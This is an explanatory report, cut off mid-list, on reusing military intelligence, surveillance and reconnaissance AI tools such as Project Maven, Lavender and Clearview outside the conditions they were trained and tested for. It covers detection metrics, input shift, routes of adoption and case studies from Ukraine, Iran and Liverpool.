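# Reusing AI tools for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance outside the conditions they were built and tested for

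## What ISR AI tools do and what reuse changes

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting and interpreting information about an adversary or an area. Its sources include drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted calls, ship transponders and social media. Since at least 2008, armed forces have collected more of this information than their analysts can look at. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations* (Cook, 2021) cites a 2014 estimate by the research organisation RAND that analysts had access to as little as 5 percent of the total. It also cites an estimate by the head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that his agency would need eight million more analysts to get through twenty years of incoming video.

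AI tools are meant to close that gap by finding objects in images, linking records, translating and summarising. Repurposing, or reuse, means using such a tool in a place, on a sensor, for a task or under a workload that its training, tests or limits did not cover. For example, a vehicle detector built for desert video might be used on a snowy front, or a chatbot bought for office work might be used to summarise intercepts. Reuse can be sensible, since the tool already exists and its users know it, but it is hard to know how much of the evidence supporting the old use still applies to the new one.

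### The main kinds of tool

A detector marks where in an image it finds the kinds of object it learned from labelled examples. A tracker follows each mark from frame to frame, so that a truck filmed for ten seconds is counted once, not three hundred times. Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI programme, started with detection in drone video (Kreps 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). Some of this software works very close to the sensor. Overwatch Imaging, for example, sells a product that sits between the camera and its crew. Its founder told Burgess (2026), in *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors*, that the US Navy sometimes does not collect data because it knows it cannot look at it. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but it matches Cook's figures.

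Other software merges many sources on one map. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, Palantir's MetaConstellation, largely from the company's own claims. The platform takes in satellite images, radar and acoustic data, ship-identification signals and social media posts. Separate models find objects in the images and identify people and places mentioned in the text. The platform alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and they can ask it questions in plain English.

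A platform like this is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines such systems by six functions. They take in all kinds of data, generate information suited to each user, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, share one body of knowledge among many people, and connect directly to existing systems. Automating those steps goes well beyond intelligence work, since it can include writing target assignments and sending them to the units that will fire. These platforms also replace older tools. By September 2026, the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them, according to the Pentagon AI chief quoted in *Maven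 is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

Other systems score people or records. Wood and colleagues, relying mainly on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, report that Israel's Lavender combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person. Clearview AI, a related face recognition system whose maker offered it to Ukraine, compares a photograph with a collection that the company puts at 10 billion images. A second analyst can check whether a detector has marked a real truck by looking at the picture, but nobody can see membership of an armed group in a list of phone calls, so a person's risk score depends on a correlation that somebody chose to trust.

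The newest tools are general-purpose models, such as the large models behind chatbots, which are not built for any one task and can be used for many. They read reports, summarise, draft and answer questions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews products including Scale AI's Donovan, a chatbot that customers can adapt with classified data. Narrower language tools do some of the same work. Primer, according to its own marketing, filters noise out of intercepted radio, translates the Russian speech and summarises it in bullet points.

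Wood and colleagues describe this variety to argue that a criticism of one kind of system need not apply to another. Bias tied to people's appearance is a serious concern for face recognition but hardly one for Primer's audio software, which is more likely to flag a harmless local expression because its training covered the dialect poorly. Invented sources are a risk with chatbots but not with vehicle detectors. Wood and colleagues want policy writers to name the technique, the capability, the step in the workflow and the arrangements for control instead of writing "AI", and to state whether the system advises, recommends or executes.

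They accept that law sometimes needs the umbrella term, and that many systems share some features of machine learning. For lack of space, they don't discuss particular deployments, although the deployment is often the only thing that reuse changes. Their argument still applies to reuse, and it covers good test results as well as criticisms, since neither automatically carries over from one system to another.

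### One video frame, from camera to analyst

A drone might film a road, for example, to supply video to a detector trained to find trucks. The camera sends each frame down a radio link, usually compressed, along with the time, the aircraft's position and the direction of the lens. Software on the ground or on the aircraft resizes the frame, or cuts it into tiles, to suit the model. The model returns a list of rectangles, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. Several rectangles may cover the same object, so the software removes the duplicates. It also drops every rectangle that scores below the threshold, the minimum score for reporting a detection. A tracker links the remaining rectangles to detections in earlier frames. The system uses the position data to convert locations in the image into map coordinates, then sends the analyst a report that it detected a truck at a particular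 bend in the road at 14:06, with a score of 0.83.

The analyst opens the clip and confirms the report, rejects it or asks for another look. A confirmed report becomes a symbol on a shared map, which will be used by people who never saw the frame and perhaps can't see the score.

An analyst who reviews every report in this chain can catch the detector's false alarms, such as a shed labelled as a truck, but not its misses. A real truck that scored 0.41 produces no report, so nobody looks at it unless someone also samples the discarded frames.

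### Counting right and wrong answers

To find out how often the detector is right, evaluators run it on pictures whose contents they already know. Suppose they use 10,000 tiles of road video and set the threshold at 0.5, with these (invented) results:

| | Truck in tile | No truck in tile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 225 | 1,125 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,775 | 8,875 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

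Prevalence is the share of examined items that are what the tool looks for, here 1,000 of 10,000, or 10 percent. Recall is the share of real targets that the tool flags, 900 of 1,000, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the tool flags, 225 of 9,000, or 2.5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets, 900 of 1,125, or 80 percent. Precision depends on prevalence because it uses both columns of the table, whereas recall and the false positive rate each use only one.

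When a tool labels image tiles, evaluators can count the tiles it correctly marks as having no truck. A detector that searches a whole frame passes over an enormous number of possible rectangles, so its correct rejections cannot be counted this way. Evaluators therefore often report its false alarms per frame, per hour or per square kilometre, and two accurate figures for the same detector can differ just because they use different units.

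Moving the threshold changes the results without changing the model. At 0.7, the same detector might flag only 700 of the trucks and 50 other tiles, so recall falls to 70 percent and precision rises to about 93 percent. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which is a military judgement. Kreps reports that NATO members already apply different confidence thresholds to their AI-enabled systems, so allies may interpret the same data differently.

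Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the truck detector is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 tiles that score near 0.8 contain a truck. A model can rank tiles in nearly the right order and still give them all scores that are too high. Under a proposal by Kreps, high-confidence identifications could authorise immediate action, medium-confidence ones could go to a human reviewer, and low-confidence ones would require more collection. Fixed bands like these make sense only if identifications that score 0.9 are correct as often in the new theatre as they were in the old one.

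### The operating envelope

These figures describe the detector only on those tiles and at that threshold. A tool's operating envelope is the set of stated conditions and tasks for which there is evidence that it works. The truck detector's envelope might be daylight colour video from 2,000 to 4,000 metres, over dry open country, with trucks at least 20 pixels long and a trained analyst checking every report. The tool may work just as well outside those conditions, but nobody has shown that it does.

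Probasco and colleagues at CSET use the word "scope" for the same idea. They want commanders to ask how well defined and understood a decision-support system's scope is, whether the training data supports its conclusions, and what the human and the machine can do as a team in the given context. Software that works out which ground a sniper can see from a given point has a narrow scope, which makes it easier to test and less likely to be used in ways nobody tested. The question about data is harder in war than elsewhere, because an enemy hides its most valuable equipment and there are few examples of it.

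They warn that modern AI systems tend to fail in settings meaningfully different from those they were trained in. For example, a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, though this is an illustration and not a measured drop in accuracy. Another example is sentiment analysis tuned to a single dialect of Arabic and then applied to social movements across the Middle East. In a real case from 2020, models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that had worked began to fail because the pandemic changed people's habits, even though the models were still being used in the same places.

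Probasco and colleagues also worry about systems whose scope is unclear from the start. They argue that operators are likely to use such a system for untested tasks if the tested ones are not clearly defined. Some early products built on language models, for example, were promoted as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to unmanned vehicles. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a shorter 2025 version of the framework, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which they authorise use.

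### Four things that reuse can change

The most obvious change is input shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Examples include snow instead of sand, infrared instead of colour, camouflage nets, and a drone that flies lower, so that each truck fills more pixels. An ordinary detector keeps returning scores after such a shift because it has no output to indicate that an image is unlike its training data.

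Sometimes the mix of items changes even though the images look the same. If the truck detector is moved from a supply route to a quiet farming district, with the same drone and the same light, the share of tiles containing a truck may drop from one in ten to one in a thousand. Recall may hold because each truck looks as it did before, but most of the detections that reach the analyst may now be false alarms. The number of false alarms also depends on the non-targets, since a district full of tractors and buses has more objects that could be mistaken for a truck than an empty desert does.

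Reuse can also change the question a tool is used to answer. "Is there a truck here?" may become "Is this truck carrying fighters?" or "Should we strike it?", and the tool's training labels don't answer either of those. Even if the software and its error rate stay the same, the errors matter more. Wood and colleagues point out that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool may make exactly the same mistakes and differ only in the significance of their output. A shift from description to forecast is easier to miss. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that reports unrest in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. Someone can check the record of past cases, but evidence that the record is accurate is not yet evidence for the forecast, because no physical law makes people repeat the pattern.

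Software tests are least likely to cover the people who use the tool and the time they have. For example, an analyst who had two minutes for each report may now get ten seconds, or the reports may go to staff who never learned what the score means. Both changes make automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, more likely. Press reports cited by Probasco and colleagues describe extensive oversight of Lavender and of Gospel, a related system that locates buildings and other structures, before October 2023. Policy shifted afterwards, and one source said, "We didn't go through them one by one". On that account, the human check lapsed whether or not anyone altered the software. Human checking can also weaken more slowly. RAND's *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* advises the US Department of the Air Force to guard against the decay of analysts'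 own skills once they rely on such tools.

Moving a tool often changes several of these conditions at once. When a detector is sent to a new front, the terrain may be new, the targets rarer and the analysts overworked, and any of these changes could then cause a run of bad reports.

### Not trained, not tested, not constrained

Critics who say a tool "was not meant for" its new use may mean any of three things. "Not trained for" means that the training data had no examples of the new use. The tool may still work, because models generalise to some extent. "Not tested for" means that nobody has measured how the tool performs in the new use, so it could perform well or badly. "Not constrained for" means that no technical lock, written limit or policy governs the new use, so nobody is obliged to ask before going ahead.

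A tool can have suitable training for a new use but lack tests or rules for it. A detector may have been trained on plenty of night video and still have no test results at night. A face-matching system might perform very well at a checkpoint where no rule specifies whose faces it may search. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a similar lack of rules in American policy in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy, 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or generates target recommendations. More training data would not fill that gap. Inadequate training is a much weaker objection to general-purpose models, since their training text touches almost every subject, so missing tests and limits matter more for them.

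Reuse also differs from a routine software update, which changes the tool but not its use. For example, the vendor retrains the truck detector on more road video and issues a new version, and testers rerun the old tests, which still apply. When a tool is reused, its software may stay identical, so there is no new version number to prompt a new test.

An update can also be a reuse. According to Kreps, developers of Ukraine's Delta system pushed sanctioned updates into the live system within days while units were fighting, and added automated target recognition along the way. Repairing the map display would be an ordinary update, but adding a recognition function gives the system a new task for which the earlier evidence counts for little. Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to carry a timestamp, the model version, the threshold and the supporting evidence. Someone reading such a log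 could identify an update immediately, but could identify a reuse only if the log also recorded the task, the place and the sensor.

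## How tools move into new uses

The shortage of analysts is the strongest reason for reusing a tool. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, describes a workforce that still scans images and marks changes largely by hand. An office short of analysts will readily try a tool that already works for another office.

Reuse is also quick and cheap. A new system takes years of budget requests, trials and training, but a unit that already has a licence and staff who know the menus can try the same software on another job within a day.

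Tools spread partly because they are easy to use. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) describes how the software company Palantir entered the US military by selling directly to units in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2011, more than three dozen special operations and marine units were using its software. They found it better at sorting large amounts of data than the Army's own system, and far easier to use. Over the next three years, the Army refused requests for it from at least 17 brigades. Palantir's reputation, which was partly undeserved, also increased demand. Its co-founder Peter Thiel claimed that the software had been essential to finding Osama bin Laden, but King concludes that it played a small part at best.

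The units were probably right that the software was easier to use. But ease of use depends on the interface, so a tool tends to stay easy to use in a new theatre even if it becomes less accurate. Users who are happy with a tool in its new setting may therefore have learned very little about its errors.

Pressure also comes from senior officials. Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that AI's advantage "applies to any number of capabilities". Some Democratic lawmakers worry that the military is ignoring guardrails in its hurry to adopt AI.

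### Four routes into use

Kreps divides military adoption of AI into four routes: official programmes, exercises, unofficial use by units, and updates during a war. She works from the few public cases, so she can describe how adoption happens but not how common each route is. Unofficial use is presumably underreported, since units have no reason to publicise it.

An official programme has a senior sponsor who is answerable for it and its own budget to pay for tests. Her main example is Maven, which went from training algorithms to live use in under a year. She also includes contracts of up to $200 million with firms such as OpenAI and Google, which brought general-purpose models into defence work without the usual acquisition delays. But the approval is for the programme, and the work inside it can change a good deal while its name in the budget stays the same.

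Exercises let soldiers try a tool under realistic but controlled conditions, and give developers quick feedback from the people who will use it. At Talisman Sabre 2025, a large allied exercise, forces used BigBear.ai's ConductorOS to combine sensor data during live-fire, amphibious, air and marine operations. Kreps warns that exercise results may overstate a tool's readiness for battle if nobody in the exercise behaves as unpredictably as an enemy would.

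She also describes "shadow" adoption, in which a unit adapts a commercial or open-source tool without going through formal acquisition. Her examples include planning displays and language models that draft intelligence summaries. In one Pacific exercise, a US soldier paired a reconnaissance drone with a first-person-view drone to improve targeting, without any directive or training for the tactic. The tactic worked, but in permissive conditions, without the jamming and spoofing that an enemy would probably use.

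Kreps's best evidence about the dangers of shadow use is that Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. The messages were encrypted, but the apps still leaked metadata. In September 2024 the Ukrainian government banned Telegram from state-issued devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements or adjust missile strikes. Kreps expects the same pattern if units turn to public AI services in the field. She thinks a ban isn't enough, and that commanders should offer secure, approved tools for the same jobs. She also thinks units that keep using other tools should report it, so that somebody at least knows which tools are shaping decisions.

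The last route is an approved wartime update, as when developers added target recognition to Ukraine's Delta system. A tool can take more than one route. Delta began as an official programme with NATO sponsorship before this update, and Maven has taken at least three routes.

### Project Maven, from drone video to targeting

In 2016 Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, joined a Pentagon strategy group that Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work had set up. Probasco (2024) writes in *Building the Tech Coalition* that Cukor persuaded the group to concentrate on AI. In 2017 Work signed the memo that created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, and put Cukor in charge. Her account draws heavily on interviews with the people who built and used the system, so it is detailed and probably somewhat favourable.

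Maven began with the narrow job of detecting objects in drone video. Pierson thinks this narrowness is why it succeeded where four decades of earlier attempts had struggled. It performed one valuable function that fitted into work analysts already did.

The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with the project. But Cukor had long wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and he found allies in the XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises around the world. One was its commander, Erik Kurilla, who had already used some of Maven's methods with special operations forces in Afghanistan, according to King. Another was Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman who became the corps's AI fires officer ("fires" means artillery, missile and air attacks).

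The corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well and that one soldier harshly criticised the use of AI for artillery. The corps kept trying in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, where soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to firing units and shooting. They started with basic simulations and worked up to live rounds against practice targets. Developers sat beside them and released changes in 90-day cycles, and a contractor, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests.

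By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. According to Probasco, the software takes in satellite and other sensor data and highlights images for analysts to review. It then sends a chosen target through the chain of command to a firing unit, and later back to analysts who assess the damage. People still choose the targets and approve the strikes, but a project that began by sorting video for analysts was now being used to suggest targets and route decisions to the artillery.

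Probasco praises the flexible research contracts that made this change of direction possible. The change also caused friction, because money and technology meant for intelligence analysis went to artillery, which set back the intelligence community's own plans. The corps made the change carefully, spending about two years practising the new task and collecting evidence on it. When an algorithm did worse after the weather changed, soldiers noticed and the developers improved it. On other occasions, operators switched algorithms off because their accuracy had dropped.

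The best-known result of this work is a comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Probasco, the corps showed that it could match the performance of that war's time-critical targeting cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in US history. The corps used about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. The figure has become a slogan for military AI, and it suggests a very large saving in labour. But it measures efficiency, not which cell picked more of the right targets. The corps was also shooting at practice targets, with sensors and networks nearly two decades newer, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the software.

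Army leaders now hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions not to shoot. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The corps used its methods in a real war in 2022, when its headquarters deployed to Wiesbaden in Germany to support Ukraine. King reports that Palantir adapted software and algorithms it had refined against ISIS, which had been used in part to map the group's leadership and its possible locations. The enemy was now a conventional army with headquarters, barracks and artillery. King thinks the corps may have helped to locate Russia's most senior general, Valery Gerasimov, before a Ukrainian strike wounded him on 1 May 2022, though he notes that much of the process is still classified. Successful strikes like this are also more likely to become public than strikes that hit an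 empty field because the location was wrong, so a handful of successes is weak evidence of how well the software worked in its new use.

The system then spread quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. Most of these users had not taken part in the exercises where the corps's soldiers learned when to distrust an algorithm.

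### A tool improvised on the first day of a war

Maven took years to reach combat commands, but an Air Force special operations team seems to have put its own tool into use almost at once. On the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, the team realised that Iranian defences put Reaper drones and other aircraft at risk. Intelligence about the threats was Top Secret, and people needed 20 to 30 minutes to move it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station.

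Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described the solution at a Senate hearing in May, Air Force Times reported. Nine crew members used AI "bots" to convert the relevant data to the lower Secret level and send it to the aircraft within two to three seconds. Conley said people were now "on the loop", meaning they supervised the process but no longer handled every step.

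Half an hour is far too long for a crew flying towards a missile battery, and the reduction in time is the easiest claim to believe. Conley also said his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days. The published account of his testimony does not include those data, the number of aircraft, how avoided losses were counted, or how often warnings were wrong, late or missing.

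The known losses don't show whether the tool reduced them. By then hostile fire had brought down an F-15E and an A-10 over Iran, and Iran had reportedly destroyed about 24 Reapers. Without the tool, losses might have been much worse or about the same. A convincing estimate would require comparing similar flights with and without the warnings, or at least counting the crews who changed course because of a warning and checking whether the threat was really there.

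The bots could also make mistakes when converting intelligence from Top Secret to Secret, which means removing whatever could expose a source. A person may have spent some of the old 20 to 30 minutes judging what to remove. A bot that removes too little puts the source at risk, while one that removes too much may leave the crew with a useless warning. Neither mistake would show up in the delivery time. These risks don't mean the team was wrong to act, because with aircraft already in danger, an untested tool may well have been better than a warning that arrived half an hour late. But it would be a mistake to cite the two-second figure as grounds for using the same bots on other intelligence, for other recipients, when there was time to test them first.

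### Across the civil-military line

Clearview AI sold its face search mainly to police. In March 2022, Reuters reported, the company gave Ukraine's defence ministry free access and proposed uses including vetting people at checkpoints, identifying the dead and reuniting refugees with their families. Because the access was free, there was no purchase, which is often when somebody has to write down what a tool is for.

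The proposed uses also differ greatly. A detective can treat a match as a lead and spend days checking it, but a soldier at a checkpoint has minutes and may detain the person in the meantime. The faces of the dead may be injured or decomposed, unlike most faces in the company's photo collection, and a wrong match could send news of a death to the wrong family. Good results from police searches would not show that the tool was accurate enough for checkpoints or for identifying the dead.

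The output of the Chinese company MizarVision's AI tool moved into a new use, though the software itself may not have changed. The firm, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI to find and label military equipment in satellite images. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* (2026), images credited to the company circulated on social media just before the war with Iran. They showed the movements of two US carrier groups and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The company does not disclose where its images come from, but some appear to be from Western providers, most of which restrict or prohibit such uses. Of the Western providers, Vantor said it sells no imagery to Chinese entities, and Planet Labs said it had checked that the wartime images were not from its satellites.

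Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, points out that a raw image needs an expert to interpret it, whereas one with the air-defence systems already labelled comes close to intelligence that a military can act on. He also notes that the same kind of imagery service can help journalists, aid workers, insurers and farmers. In his view, the most important question is whether a fighting force has built the product into its operations. The supplier may not know, because if it posts an image publicly, a targeting cell can use it without a contract or licence and without telling the company.

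It is less certain than the headlines suggest that Iran used the tagged satellite images for targeting. In March, NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* found no confirmed evidence that it had, although Iran had struck several of the bases shown in the posts. In early April, Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) relayed an ABC News report, based on US defence intelligence, that Iranian forces were using the images to refine their targeting. The tags reportedly let them identify equipment in minutes instead of hours. Other US officials and experts who spoke to the Inquirer disagreed about whether such firms were a real threat or were exaggerating what they could do.

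When the US government imposed sanctions in May, its wording was narrower than the intelligence claim. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said MizarVision had "published open-source images" of US military activity. It said a different company, The Earth Eye, had provided satellite imagery to Iran.

In September US officials linked Chinese-sourced images to the July missile strike that killed three American soldiers at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. They would not name the firms involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. A White House official said no outside help had improved Iran's ability to strike US targets. The analysts and former officials quoted thought the imagery was probably one of several sources, along with Iran's own satellites, human agents and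 Russian support.

Ordinary maps might have been another source. Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, found that Google Maps labelled the headquarters and a gym at Camp Buehring in Kuwait, both of which Iranian strikes destroyed. These bases are large, long established and not secret, so a match between the bases in MizarVision's posts and the bases that Iran hit is very little evidence that Iran used the posts. It is plausible that Iran used the tags and saved time by doing so, but nobody has published evidence that a particular strike depended on them, or figures on how often the tags were right.

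Methods can also move in the opposite direction, from war to public health. In autumn 2020 the British Army sent 8 Engineer Brigade to Liverpool, where the city and the government were about to offer COVID tests to everyone, with or without symptoms. The brigade had some 2,000 soldiers, too few to put testing sites everywhere. King, who interviewed several of the people involved, writes that its commander, Brigadier Joe Fossey, a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan, approached the virus as he would have an insurgency. He asked where the virus was, where his own people were, and where they needed to be.

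The first testing sites went wherever the council could quickly arrange access, and one officer called the choice "a bit of a knee-jerk reaction". Two map specialists then worked out better locations, starting with population density and adding measurements of the virus in waste water and test results from CIPHA, a health data system that the University of Liverpool had helped to build. They drew up a "neglect map" of people who had gone longest without a testing site within a 15-minute walk. The early sites had favoured affluent areas, while infections were concentrated in the poorest and most crowded ones. The brigade had calculated that mobile sites needed to be within 800 metres of people's homes, so the specialists measured distance along streets rather than in a straight line. They also tracked attendance, which showed that after about ten days a fixed site had tested nearly everyone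 who would use it.

King reports that by mid-December case rates had fallen by 20 percent and COVID hospital admissions by 43 percent, although elsewhere in the article he puts the fall in admissions at around a quarter. The city's restaurants and hotels could open for Christmas while neighbouring cities stayed locked down. These results are for the whole testing campaign and don't measure what the maps contributed, let alone what AI did. King thinks the decisive factor was the close cooperation between the soldiers and the health workers.

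Liverpool is a good example of reuse, but for reasons that would be hard to reproduce in a war. If the brigade put a site in the wrong place, hardly anyone came, and the soldiers could see that within days and move it, having wasted some time and money. They also faced no enemy trying to deceive them. The brigade had to work within civilian controls on data. The National Health Service at first resisted sharing its records, and the dashboards that the soldiers eventually saw contained only aggregate figures, without names. King admits that going straight from Liverpool to a military operation would be an "evidential leap", but argues, with Ukraine as his second case, that Liverpool is highly relevant to how armies will use data. That seems fair for the general approach of combining several imperfect sources to decide where to send scarce people. It is much less convincing for accuracy, since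 a strike on the wrong building can't be undone.

### The case for using the tools more widely

Many people who know these systems well think that underusing them is the bigger mistake. In a paper published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, Pierson argues that the problem is adoption, not innovation. The paper carries a disclaimer that the views are hers alone. She considers computer vision mature at detecting change across wide areas and following objects over time, but says institutions hinder its use. Classification rules keep developers from the images they need to retrain their models. Approval procedures freeze a model at one version while the enemy changes its equipment. Pilot projects multiply, but few lead to lasting use.

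She also thinks that intelligence agencies hold AI to a higher standard than they hold people, because they expect a system to be accurate, explainable and resistant to deception all at once. She draws a comparison with radiology, where the most effective tools make a first pass over the scans and leave the diagnosis to doctors. She warns that Chinese forces could be detecting troop movements in near real time while American leaders wait for one person after another to review the pictures.

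People worried about errors may underrate this argument. A reused detector should be compared with what would happen without it, and often nobody would look at the images at all. A detector that finds only half the trucks in a new theatre still finds trucks that would otherwise be missed, provided that its false alarms don't take up too much of the few available analysts' time. People sometimes make serious errors too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures.

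Their own proposal is to use decision-support systems for more than targeting, and the first of their two examples is ammunition resupply. If artillery units fire faster with Maven's help, they will also run out of shells faster, and planning resupply with spreadsheets and slides is slow. Software could track stocks, place orders and produce a delivery plan in minutes, much as parcel companies already do.

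The other example is the planning of air missions, which currently takes 72 hours. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the aircraft fly, because a late addition forces changes throughout the schedule. The new target may take an aircraft from another mission, which then needs a different tanker or a crew qualified to use a different weapon. According to a 2005 study that the two authors cite, the stage that matches aircraft to missions takes 12 to 18 hours. They think software could produce a first version in minutes that people could then review and refine in a few hours.

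These uses are attractive because a logistics officer can read a delivery plan and object to it before any truck leaves, and a bad plan is usually less harmful than a bad strike. The authors say that the systems they describe do not yet exist, that soldiers and developers would have to build them together, and that language models should have tightly limited roles. They don't suggest simply applying Maven to the problem. They think the hardest part of building the systems would be getting data on stocks, aircraft and crew qualifications out of the separate files of hundreds of units.

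Even so, they promise improvements on a par with "20 do the work of 2,000", a figure from artillery targeting. That figure is evidence that the Army can reorganise a slow process around good software, but it doesn't show how well a new system would predict ammunition use or cope with a depot whose stock figures are two days old. The parcel companies' record has the same limitation because, as the authors acknowledge, UPS does not deliver off-road or in contested territory. The authors also list data unlike the training data among the risks. Pierson similarly writes that, for images used in targeting, developers must validate a model "across sensors, conditions, and time", and she counts that requirement among the reasons why adoption is slow.

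The two sides disagree less than their slogans imply. Those who want wider use mostly accept that each new task needs its own evidence, and those who worry about reuse can hardly object to testing more tools for more jobs. They disagree about how much evidence is enough and who bears the consequences of waiting for it. Probasco's proposal for a shared military library of approved software shows how hard it is to settle these questions in practice. She wants a tool built for one unit to be available to others "if the use cases are fundamentally the same". Two units that both look for vehicles from the air may believe they meet this condition, although they work over different terrain and in different weather.

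## New sensors, places and weather

A change of terrain or weather can matter a great deal because a detector learns to find trucks from example images. Developers train it on thousands of images in which people have drawn rectangles around the trucks. The model predicts where the trucks are, and the training software measures how far the predictions are from the human-drawn rectangles, then slightly adjusts the model's millions of internal numbers to reduce the error. Over many rounds, this strengthens the model's response to whichever pixel patterns best predict the rectangles. These include patterns a person would use, such as the straight edges of a cargo bed, and patterns that merely accompanied trucks in those images, such as a plume of dust or a pale road.

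People who label training images can add false cues without noticing. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) rechecked a public collection of landmine photographs and found that some of the rectangles meant to mark mines enclosed a ground marker or a tag instead. A model could score well on these photographs by detecting tags, then fail in a field where the mines are untagged.

A new setting can remove the useful patterns, the accidental ones or both. If a drone flies twice as high with the same lens, each truck covers about a quarter as many pixels, and its wheels and windows blur. The wheels aren't visible from directly overhead. Snow hides the pale road and softens edges. A thermal camera records heat, so painted markings largely vanish and a warm engine may be the brightest part of the vehicle.

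Camouflage is a change in conditions that the enemy makes deliberately. Russian forces have painted some trucks in bold stripes to confuse machine vision, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. That figure is a practitioner's estimate, not a test result.

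### Input shift, formally

Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct label. A tool is trained and tested on images from one distribution, p_old(*x*), and then reused on images from another, p_new(*x*). In a pure input shift, these distributions differ but the labelling rule, p(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, snow-covered trucks may be much more common in the new images, but their correct label is still "truck".

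Let e(*x*) be the chance that the detector gets image *x* wrong. Its average error in the old use is the sum of p_old(*x*) × e(*x*) over all images, and in the new use it is the sum of p_new(*x*) × e(*x*). The software hasn't changed, so e(*x*) is the same in both sums, and any difference in average error comes from the change from p_old(*x*) to p_new(*x*).

A hypothetical detector misses 5 percent of trucks on bare ground and 60 percent in snow. If 2 percent of the trucks in its test are in snow, its measured miss rate is 6.1 percent. That figure is still correct for the test's mix of snow and bare ground, but on a front where 90 percent of the trucks are in snow, the same detector misses 54.5 percent.

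In practice, the labelling rule often changes as well. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told The Wire China that the project's algorithms in Ukraine could not pick out tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. If the training labels counted every tank, damaged or not, a detector that marks a wreck is applying its old rule correctly, but someone who wants to know which tanks can still fight needs a different rule.

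The move from ground-level to aerial images was an early and well-studied case. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists nine difficulties of aerial images, including tiny figures, overhead angles, moving cameras, haze and air turbulence. It reports that one widely used detector, Cascade R-CNN, scored 50 percent lower on drone images than on ground-level photographs, and another, Faster R-CNN, scored 30 percent lower on a different aerial collection. These results are now dated, since researchers have built many detectors for aerial images. They also overstate the effect of unfamiliarity, because a person ten pixels tall is harder to find even for a model trained on such images.

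### Thermal cameras that look for drones

A more recent benchmark measures input shift in much more detail. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, studied cameras that watch for drones, so here the drone is the target. They used three public collections, all filmed in the same long-wave infrared band:

- CST Anti-UAV has about 238,000 frames from cameras on the ground and on drones. It covers cities, forests and water, by day and night, in several seasons and in fog.
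- Hamburg2 has 66,438 images. Two different cameras filmed the same flights, over a harbour for the training images and a university campus for the test images.
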